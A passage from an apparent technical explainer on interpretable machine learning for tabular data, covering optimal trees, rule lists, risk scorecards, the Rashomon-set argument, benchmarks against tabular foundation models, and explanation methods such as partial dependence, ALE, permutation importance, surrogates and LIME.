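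Critics have also argued since the 1990s that searching so many trees invites overfitting. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees did overfit small datasets if their size was not tuned. Once they chose the size by testing on held-back rows, the optimal trees did better than greedy ones of the same depth, even with noisy labels. For trees that predict a number, Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026) prove in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* that the part of the error due to limited data is at most proportional to L × log(nd)/n, for L leaves, n rows and d features. If the right splits were known in advance, this part would be about L/n, so having to search for them adds only a factor of log(nd).

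### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, derived this one from records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
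2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 22-year-old with five prior offences does not match the second rule but matches the third. With one prior offence, the same person matches none of the rules, and the model predicts no. Any reader can see that the model uses age and sex, and can object to their use.

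CORELS also uses branch and bound. Later rules can't change the prediction for anyone covered by an earlier rule, so the errors of the first few rules set a lower bound on the errors of every list that begins with them. CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove that it was the best. On the Florida data, its lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool whose maker does not disclose how it works.

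### Scorecards

A scorecard gives points for each condition that holds and converts the total into a risk. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) produced the following card for patients having a breast lesion biopsied.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 |

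A 65-year-old with an oval lesion and a circumscribed margin scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which the card's table converts to a 13.8% risk of cancer. Without the circumscribed margin, the score would be 1 and the risk 42.4%. The card is a logistic regression model with whole-number coefficients, and its table closely follows 1/(1 + e^(−(score − 2)/3.3)).

Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its coefficients produces a scorecard, but the rounding can lose information. Liu and colleagues give the example of coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This drops three features and makes the strongest one equal to the next two. Multiplying the coefficients by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the risk table can undo the multiplication. But there are infinitely many possible multipliers, and rounding each coefficient separately ignores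 their combined effect.

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches directly for the whole-number points that minimise log loss plus a penalty for each feature on the card, so it needs no rounding. It can also prove that it has found the best points. If a card proven to be the best is still too inaccurate, the restrictions on it are too tight, and a better search will not help. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a card for predicting seizures in intensive care. The search can become very slow as the number of features grows.

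FasterRisk skips the proof of overall optimality so that it can finish in minutes. It adds one feature at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step. It then looks for models that are almost as good but use different features. For each model, it scales the coefficients by each of 20 multipliers and rounds them one at a time, accounting for the effect on the loss.

The user receives a collection of cards, which may disagree about individual patients. A second card for the breast data drops the oval shape and adds one point for being 45 or over. The two cards rank patients in the test data about equally well, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. But the second card gives the same 65-year-old a score of −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 and a risk of 21.9%, rather than the first card's 13.8%.

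### What a proof of optimality leaves out

An "optimal" model is the best only among those that can be built from the conditions the program could choose from. Most of these methods need yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn a credit limit into conditions such as "below 50,000". Van der Linden and colleagues cut each numeric feature at ten points. A common shortcut is to consider only thresholds that fall between neighbouring cases with different outcomes. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

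Babbar and colleagues instead train a boosted model and keep the thresholds it relies on. On samples of 2,000 rows from four datasets, this reduced several thousand conditions to between 40 and 60 with almost no increase in loss. The first program to search numeric features directly, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), was *Quant-BnB*, which appeared in 2022 and handles trees of at most three levels.

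The proof also covers only the recorded data. If asthma appears to protect pneumonia patients in the records, a better search will exploit that pattern more reliably. The label in the Florida data can reflect only offences that came to the authorities' attention, so it is a proxy for reoffending that partly measures policing. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are predictive, not causal, and unsuitable for making policy. A small tree can also mislead readers when it omits a relevant feature simply because it already uses a correlated one.

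Vidal and Ferry quote the remark that "understandable models have understandable flaws", but someone who knows the subject has to look for those flaws. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could read the simpler model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and improve its predictions.

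## Does a readable model predict less accurately?

Many modellers assume that a model simple enough to read must give up some accuracy. Leo Breiman argued this in his 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics, which contrasted statisticians, who assume a form for the process that generated their data, with machine learning researchers, who care mainly about how well a model predicts. He sided with the researchers but saw a drawback in their approach, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

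Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment that Rudin recounts. His models with 27 to 36 features all performed equally well on test data. He tried to capture interactions by making small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, but nothing improved on his single overall scorecard. That scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

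In 2019 Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. In her 2025 reply to Breiman, she argues that on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, very sparse models predict about as well as black boxes. The two disagree partly about what counts as simple. Breiman seems to have meant linear models and CART trees, whereas Rudin includes GAMs and optimised trees, which he lacked the computing power to explore.

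### From noisy outcomes to simple models

Rudin's explanation starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. For a class of models F, a loss L and a margin θ, it is

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ}

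where L(best) is the lowest loss in the class. If the best tree has a log loss of 0.43 and the margin is 0.01, every tree with a loss of 0.44 or less belongs to the set. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also defines the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the whole class that falls inside the set.

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues developed the argument over several papers. It runs roughly as follows.

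1. Outcomes are noisy. Two customers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can get both right.
2. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. A modeller who notices this moves to a simpler class of models.
3. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
4. If the set of good models is large enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of similar functions, that neighbourhood probably contains a simpler one. Near a wiggly curve, for example, there is usually a smoother curve that gives almost the same predictions.
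5. A simple model therefore costs little accuracy.

Noise also makes good models hard to tell apart. If a model classifies 82% of 9,054 test customers correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. At 99.9% accuracy, the standard error is 0.03 points, and we can detect much smaller differences between models.

### Where the argument can fail

The first premise is false when the features almost fully determine the label. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that this is why complex neural networks dominate in images and language. Some tables are like this too. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, a company that develops models for tables, mentions two datasets on which AUC already exceeds 0.997, one on contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcies of Polish companies. The second shows that even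 financial data are not always noisy.

The second step depends on how the modeller responds when a complex model does badly on new data. They could collect more rows or average many trees instead of choosing a simpler class of model.

The fourth step works only if the simple class approximates the complex one well. Strong interactions can prevent this, as they did for single-curve models on the bike rental data. The argument also requires the many good models to be different functions. Swapping two units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so the network has a vast number of equally good settings that compute the same function, and possibly none of them is readable. Even if a good simple model exists, a program still has to find it, which is why methods such as SPLIT matter.

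How much lost accuracy counts as "little" is a practical question outside the theory. A difference of half a percentage point is within the noise on a test set of 9,054 customers, but it would mean 5,000 more mistakes for a lender that decides on a million applications.

### Benchmarks of readable models

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretable models are less accurate by comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned each model extensively and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, a modest claim that still allows a black box to be more accurate on some datasets. One of the researchers,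 Mathias Kraus, had led the development of IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, by Mattia Billa and colleagues, used many more datasets but compared interpretable methods only with each other. It therefore can't show how much accuracy people lose by using a readable model, though it does show how much accuracy depends on which one they use. The researchers count sixteen methods, nine for predicting numbers (regression) and seven for yes-or-no outcomes (classification), but four appear in both groups, so twelve are distinct.

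EBMs ranked first across the 137 regression datasets. IGANN, symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) and a polynomial model followed, while plain linear models and decision trees ranked lower. The top models mostly kept their ranks when the researchers made the test outcomes differ systematically from the training outcomes.

On the 79 classification datasets, EBMs performed slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, performed badly. The rest showed no reliable order. The best method varied by dataset, and properties such as size, class balance and overlap between the classes did not predict which it would be. A modeller with a yes-or-no outcome should probably try several methods.

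GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary ones, and so easier to read, and they predicted almost as well. However, they took about 100 times as long to train.

### Tabular foundation models

Most of this debate took place when boosted trees were the strongest black boxes for tables. Since 2025, tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known families, have overtaken them on standard benchmarks. These networks learn from artificial tables, each generated by a random chain of causes and effects. Given the labelled rows of a new problem and the rows to predict, they return predictions without further training. They are at least as opaque as boosted trees, because each prediction depends on all the labelled rows and on millions of weights.

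Early versions of TabPFN struggled with large tables. The first could handle 1,000 rows and the second 10,000, while the current one can handle a million. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that the second version scored 0.773 and 0.741 on two large sets of intensive-care records, where XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792. TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on small diabetes and heart disease datasets.

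TabArena is a public benchmark that compares methods, including EBMs, on 51 tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints its full leaderboard of 99 entries, ranked by Elo, a chess rating in which the gap between two entries' scores implies how often one beats the other. The last column gives the average percentage by which error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

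| Model | Elo | Implied chance of beating the EBM | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

TabPFN ran with its default settings, while the other four scores are for tuned models combined into ensembles. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than an ensemble, scores 1,220. Foundation models have widened the accuracy gap between readable models and the best ones. A tuned EBM should beat CatBoost on about three tables in ten, but almost never beat TabPFN-3.5.

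Elo can exaggerate small differences because it counts wins regardless of their size. The error column can too, since raising AUC from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the remaining error. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models typically gain two to four percentage points of accuracy over boosted trees, but this figure depends on the benchmark. *TabTune* ranks a model called OrionMSP above boosted trees, but on TabArena OrionMSP has an Elo of only 1,085, well below the EBM's.

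EBMs do worse on TabArena's 13 regression tables, where even the tuned ensemble ranks below XGBoost with default settings. But Jia and colleagues' EBM, with four interactions taken from TabPFN, ranked above XGBoost on regression datasets with under 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. Its average rank among six models was 2.3, compared with 3.3 for XGBoost and 1.6 for TabPFN. The extra flexibility of boosted trees may improve accuracy only on larger or more complicated tables.

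Rudin wrote in July 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. That is hard to defend for tables in general given the TabArena leaderboard, although TabArena mixes noisy problems with nearly noise-free ones. In Prior Labs' figures, TabPFN-3.5 leads CatBoost by about as much on the 15 larger tables as on the 36 smaller ones, although pretraining might be expected to help mainly on small tables, which have less data to learn from. In both groups, switching to the best method would cut CatBoost's error by about nine percentage points more than TabPFN-3.5's.

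On one very noisy problem, her claim holds up well. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had reported a past heart attack. After removing two features that directly reflected a heart diagnosis, they obtained AUCs of 0.8430 for the EBM, 0.8439 for CatBoost, 0.8440 for TabICL and 0.8405 for logistic regression. Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best model and the worst. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The study did not include the foundation models released in 2026, but since ten such different models performed so similarly, a newer one may not do much better.

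The foundation models' lead also shrinks under conditions closer to real use. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes tables where the test rows come from a later period or from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. Judging by Elo scores, TabPFN-3.5 beats CatBoost on classification tasks about 93% of the time on TabArena but 77% on BeyondArena. Prior Labs acknowledges that tuned conventional neural networks still do best on grouped, time-ordered and very large tables. The published BeyondArena rankings do not include EBMs, so they don't yet show how much accuracy a readable model gives up on time-ordered data, which matters most to lenders because they always predict the future from the past.

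### Making foundation models readable

A foundation model can supply interactions for an EBM, and it can also produce a readable model itself. GAMformer, from 2024, outputs the curves of a GAM in a single pass.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last stage of TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of the training labels:

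prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The weights are positive, add up to 1, and are larger for training cases that the network places close to the new one. A doctor could then look up the past patients behind a prediction. Across 55 datasets, the average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 83.1% for a single run of the original TabICL.

But that version spread the weight as widely as if it covered 29% of the training cases equally, which would be 290 patients out of 1,000. When the researchers limited each prediction to five cases, accuracy fell to 81.3%, so giving a person less to read measurably reduced accuracy. How the network measures similarity also remains opaque. In a diabetes dataset, the five selected patients tended to resemble the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, which is medically sensible, but the researchers learned this only by analysing the selections afterwards.

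Other researchers study the network's internal workings. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) recovered the intermediate steps of arithmetic problems from TabPFN's internal values and found that the correct answer was present before the last layer. Such findings may eventually help developers, but they do not explain to rejected applicants why they were rejected.

### Choosing among equally good models

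When many models are about equally accurate, a small lead on the test set is a poor reason to pick one. The modeller can instead prefer one that uses fewer features, satisfies monotonic constraints or is consistent with what experts know. A lender can also look for a fairer model among them. Equally good models can differ, however, in which features matter.

To choose well, people need to see the alternatives. *VAR* (2025) describes TimberTrek, which arranges near-optimal decision trees in a circular chart so that users can browse them.

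Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained 92 similarly accurate versions of an EBM on bike rentals, varying the features, the number of interactions, the detail of the curves and the monotonic constraints. In an experiment with 108 people, a program learned from each participant's responses which version to show next. People ended up with different models, but they did not understand them measurably better than a control group understood models that were not personalised. When choosing a model, factors such as its errors or its effect on particular groups therefore probably deserve more weight than personal taste.

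The choice of model can also change what happens to individuals. Two models that are each right about 82% of customers could disagree about as many as 36% of them, if they were never wrong about the same customer. Real models usually share many of their mistakes, so they disagree far less. In the heart attack study, the EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, despite nearly identical AUCs. Part of that difference may be due to training, since Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave extra weight to heart attacks in the conventional models only. Still, one model could flag a person for screening when another, equally accurate overall, would not.

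## How can the overall behaviour of a black box be described?

A lender that chooses boosted trees or TabPFN over a readable model still needs to know roughly how the predictions depend on each feature. Several methods can show this using only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work with any model. They differ mainly in which inputs they give the model, and many of their faults come from using unrealistic ones.

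### The average prediction

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average prediction changes with one feature:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ g(v, other features of case i)

Here g is the model, n is the number of cases and v is a value of the chosen feature. To find the partial dependence at a credit limit of 50,000 in the Taiwan data, a program sets every customer's limit to 50,000, keeps the other 22 features unchanged and averages the 30,000 predictions. Repeating this for other limits gives a curve. For an additive model without pairwise terms, the curve on the log-odds scale is the feature's shape function, moved up or down by a constant.

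For a model with interactions, the average can be badly misleading. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have a steady income and half have an irregular one, and a black box predicts these risks of default:

| Loan length | Steady income | Irregular income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| 3 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 years | 25% | 15% | 20% |
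| 5 years | 30% | 10% | 20% |

Changing the loan length from one year to five moves every borrower's predicted risk by 20 percentage points, up for some and down for others. These changes cancel out in the average, so the partial dependence plot is a flat line at 20% and loan length appears not to matter.

### One line per case

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting individual predictions before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one line for each borrower, showing how the prediction changes when only the loan length changes. In the example, half the lines rise from 10% to 30%, half fall from 30% to 10%, and they cross at three years. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the lines.

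Goldstein and colleagues showed the same effect in a trained model. They generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one feature when a second feature was positive, and fell by 5 when the second feature was negative. They then trained a boosted model on them. Its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, while its ICE lines formed a clear cross.

Real ICE plots are messier because the lines start at different heights. A centred version subtracts each line's starting value, so they all start at zero and only the changes remain. If the model has no interactions involving the feature, the centred lines coincide. For a model that predicts probabilities, this test for interactions works only on the log-odds scale.

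The lines reveal an interaction but don't identify the other feature, so the modeller has to look for it, for example by colouring the lines according to the value of a second feature. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. On average, the age of the houses made little difference to the predicted price. The colours showed that the lines mostly rose with age in neighbourhoods where houses had more rooms than the median, and fell in the others.

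### People who cannot exist

Both kinds of plot change one feature and leave the rest alone, which can produce unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses age and years of credit history. To compute the partial dependence at age 25, the program sets everyone's age to 25. A 60-year-old with 38 years of credit history then becomes a 25-year-old with the same 38 years, which is impossible.

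The model still returns a prediction for this person, but no training case resembles them, so the prediction is an extrapolation that depends on quirks of the algorithm. A tree returns the average for the leaf where the impossible person lands, and a neural network's output can vary widely.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, measured how accurate partial dependence curves are when two features are almost equal in every case. The data were artificial, and the outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. Apley trained neural networks on 50 random samples of 200 cases each. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. A good test score does not rule out this problem, because the test cases lie in the same narrow band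 as the training cases.

One remedy is a marginal plot, which averages the predictions only for people who really are about 25. Because people aged 25 also have short credit histories, the curve mixes the effects of the two features. The age curve would slope even if the model ignored age and used only credit history.

### Adding up small changes

Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. For age, the procedure is as follows.

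1. Divide the ages into intervals that contain about the same number of people.
2. For each person in an interval, say 25 to 30, predict once with the age set to 30 and once with it set to 25. Leave everything else unchanged and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval onwards, then shift the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

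As a formula, with interval k running from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and containing nₖ people:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [g(zₖ, others of i) − g(zₖ₋₁, others of i)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to v, and the inner sum covers the people in each interval. If the average change is −2 points between 25 and 30 and −1 point between 30 and 35, the curve falls by 3 points over the ten years. Each person's credit history is the same in both predictions, so whatever it adds to the score cancels out. Nobody's age changes by more than the width of an interval, so the program rarely extrapolates far. On Apley's artificial data, the ALE curves stayed close to the truth in all 50 samples.

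The method also needs only two predictions per person, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50. On the Taiwan data, that is 60,000 predictions instead of 1.5 million.

However, ALE is still an average. In the loan example, if both income groups are equally common at every loan length, the differences of +5 and −5 points cancel and the ALE curve is flat too. Its shape can also be hard to interpret when features are correlated and interact. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two standardised features with correlation ρ. The partial dependence on the first feature is zero everywhere, while its ALE curve is ρ(x² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. Apley argues that it is unclear which curve is more meaningful, and that people should look at the two features together. Each stretch of an ALE curve also comes from different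 people, so when features interact, the total change between 25 and 60 may not match the change for any one person.

### Shuffling a feature

These curves show the direction of an effect. Permutation importance instead measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. A program shuffles one column, so that each customer receives another customer's value, and compares the losses:

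importance = average loss after shuffling − average loss before

If shuffling PAY_0 raised a model's log loss from 0.43 to 0.47, the importance of PAY_0 would be 0.04. This number doesn't show whether higher values of PAY_0 raise or lower the prediction, but unlike an average curve, it includes the effects of interactions with other features. In the loan example, shuffling the loan lengths would change most predictions.

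Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained a neural network on the bike rental data. The working-day feature ranked fifth of ten by how much its ALE curve varies, but second, behind the hour, by permutation importance. Working days have rush-hour peaks that days off lack, and these differences largely cancel when averaged over the hours.

Permutation importance also depends on which data are shuffled. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a boosted model to predict pure noise from 20 unrelated features. On test data, permutation importance showed every feature as irrelevant, because none of them helped accuracy. An importance measure based on Shapley values showed that the model's predictions nevertheless depended on many of them. Permutation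 importance on test data can therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether a model uses a feature at all. Molnar and colleagues also advise repeating the shuffle and retraining the model several times, since a single result may be partly due to chance.

Equally good models can rely on different features, so *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) computes the lowest and highest importance that a feature has across the Rashomon set, the models of a given kind that perform about equally well. If the lowest value is well above zero, every model in the set relies on the feature.

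### Shuffling correlated features

Shuffling ages produces the same impossible borrowers as partial dependence. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

A test of the consequences used artificial data with ten features of known weight. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above three others with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order, because a straight line that fits the data extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is also straight.

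A linear model with interactions can still predict badly on shuffled data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained a regression with pairwise interactions on the Boston house prices. It explained 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average price for every neighbourhood would give an error of only about 84. The shuffled rows evidently led to absurd predictions.

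Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle. Their first method converts the values to a bell-curve scale, which keeps the results within the observed range. It then predicts each person's age, for example, from the other features and shuffles only the differences between actual and predicted ages. A 60-year-old with a long credit history might become 57, but not 22. With this method, the importance of the zoning feature fell from 220 to 0.72. A second restricted method gave 54, so the result depends heavily on how one models the correlations.

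Restricting the shuffle also changes what the importance score measures. Zhu and Apley work this out for a linear model with standardised features and squared error. A feature with weight β has an ordinary permutation importance of 2β². If its correlation with another feature is ρ, its conditional importance is 2β²(1 − ρ²). For example, a feature with weight 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with a second feature has an ordinary importance of 2 but a conditional importance of 0.38. An uncorrelated feature with weight 0.5 scores 0.5 on both measures, so it ranks below the first feature on ordinary importance and above it on conditional importance.

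Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Ordinary importance measures how strongly this model's predictions depend on age, though its calculation includes people who could not exist. Conditional importance measures how much age adds once the model has the credit history, which is what a lender needs to know when deciding whether to stop collecting ages. A low conditional number does not show that the model ignores age, because age and credit history can each make the other look unnecessary. Molnar and colleagues describe ordinary methods as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data.

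Another option is to drop the feature, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. This avoids testing the model on people who couldn't exist and ranks features similarly to conditional importance, but it shows what a new model could do without the feature, not how the existing one behaves.

Researchers disagree about which fault is worse. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling or retraining. Zhu and Apley consider understated importance just as serious as extrapolation, and propose a measure built from ALE differences that aims to avoid both. Borgonovo and colleagues tried different ALE-based measures and criticised one for rating correlated features as highly as uncorrelated ones of equal weight, though that rating is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard. The dispute is therefore partly about what "importance" should mean, which no experiment can settle. It is often safer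 to shuffle age and credit history as one unit, keeping each person's pair of values intact.

### Imitating the black box

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. Hall describes how a modeller can build one by running the black box on a dataset and training a small decision tree to reproduce its predictions from the same inputs. Features near the top of the tree are probably important to the black box, and features directly above or below each other may interact. Hall recommends checking these signs against partial dependence and ICE plots.

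One way to describe a black box's overall behaviour is to train a decision tree to imitate it. The black box can label any number of new cases, so Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, generates extra cases to avoid choosing the tree's lower splits from only a few rows. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), the resulting trees matched the black box better than CART trees did on every problem tested.

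Like other greedy trees, a greedy surrogate can miss an interaction such as the one in the loan example. Vidal and Ferry suggest using the optimal tree methods instead, with the black box's outputs as labels. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) studies trees with a small additive model in each leaf. Such a tree would reproduce the loan example exactly with one split on income type and a straight line for each group.

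### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate h matches the black box g. The usual measure for numeric predictions is

R² = 1 − Σ(g(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))² / Σ(g(xᵢ) − ḡ)²

where ḡ is the black box's average prediction. An R² of 1 means a perfect match on the cases tested, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting ḡ. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a recent test on 32 medical models. A language model that could only query them built surrogates whose log-odds differed from the originals by 0.126 on average, enough to turn a 50% risk into 53%. A human analyst's surrogates differed by 0.186. The language model did worst on neural networks, with an average R² of 0.923.

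A surrogate with a high R² can still make large errors for some people. Suppose a surrogate matches a credit model exactly for 9,800 of 10,000 applicants but is off by 30 percentage points for the other 200. If the credit model's predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average squared gap is 0.02 × 30² = 18 and the variance is 400, so R² is 1 − 18/400 = 0.955. The 200 applicants may well share an unusual combination of features that the surrogate tree is too small to represent. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable and reporting the share of cases with an acceptable fit.

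A surrogate may match a black box's predictions but reach them differently. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity (matching the predictions) from internal fidelity (matching how the model reaches them). If age and credit history are strongly correlated, a tree that splits on credit history can closely imitate a black box that uses only age. A lender who used the tree to describe the black box would then wrongly report that it relies on credit history.

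Vidal and Ferry describe a method that converts a random forest or a set of boosted trees into the smallest single tree that makes identical predictions for every possible input. That tree may still be far too large to read.

Fidelity also doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts real outcomes. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that linear surrogates could match a neural network closely while losing the extra accuracy that justified using the network. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Anyone who plans to use a surrogate for predictions should therefore first train the same kind of simple model on the recorded outcomes and compare the two models' accuracy.

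## How is a single prediction explained?

The feature that matters most to a lender's model overall may not be the one that raised a rejected applicant's score. If late payments matter most, for example, an applicant who has always paid on time must have been rejected for some other reason. Most methods that explain a single prediction either divide the score among the applicant's features or look for a change that would reverse the decision.

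A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show how they work. Suppose it predicts these risks of default:

| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Late payment | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An applicant with both a late payment and high card use has a predicted risk of 0.60. Without the late payment the risk would be 0.20, so the late payment seems to account for 0.40. Card use likewise seems to account for 0.30, but these add up to 0.70, more than the whole prediction. This happens because the features interact. A late payment alone adds 0.20 to the lowest risk and high card use alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing one feature at a time counts this extra 0.20 twice.

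### LIME: a linear model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a surrogate method that approximates the black box only near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), mainly for text and images. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default version for numeric tables, which works as follows.

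1. The program divides each feature into four bins that hold equal numbers of training rows.
2. It invents 5,000 new rows. For each feature in each row, it picks a bin at random and then a value inside that bin.
3. It runs the black box on all the invented rows.
4. It marks each feature of an invented row 1 if it falls in the same bin as the applicant's value, and 0 if not. Rows with more matches get more weight.
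5. It fits a linear model to the black box's predictions, using the marks as inputs, and reports the largest coefficients.

The linear model g minimises

Σ weight × (black box's prediction − g's prediction)² + penalty for complexity

and the weight of a row that differs from the applicant in k features is exp(−k/2ν²). The number ν, called the width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

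*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as 0.75√d for d features, while Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d). Neither width is very local, because a row that differs from the applicant in every feature still has 41% of the weight of a perfect match under the first formula and 51% under the second. Halving the first width would reduce the 41% to 3%.

The width changes the explanation whenever features interact. If the invented rows contain the four combinations in the example equally often, the default width gives late payment a coefficient of 0.32 and card use 0.22. A very large width gives 0.30 and 0.20. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach 0.40 and 0.30, if we ignore LIME's small penalty on large coefficients.

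With more features, changing the width can even reverse the direction of an effect. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on 800 rows of a German credit dataset and explained its predictions for the other 200. When they halved the width from the median distance between rows, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so a feature could seem to raise an applicant's score at one width and lower it at the other.

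Researchers don't agree on how to choose the width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width when the black box is highly nonlinear, since a straight line fits only a small part of a sharp curve. But with a small width, few of the invented rows have much weight, so the coefficients are less stable. Garreau and von Luxburg advise a large width.

LIME's explanation also depends on the bins it uses for each feature. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model's prediction for a case near the middle of every feature's range. With five bins instead of four, all ten coefficients fell almost to zero. This happened because, for a linear model, LIME compares the average value in the case's bin with the average in the other bins, and these are nearly equal for a middle bin. Two applicants who fall in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the black box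 gives them different scores.

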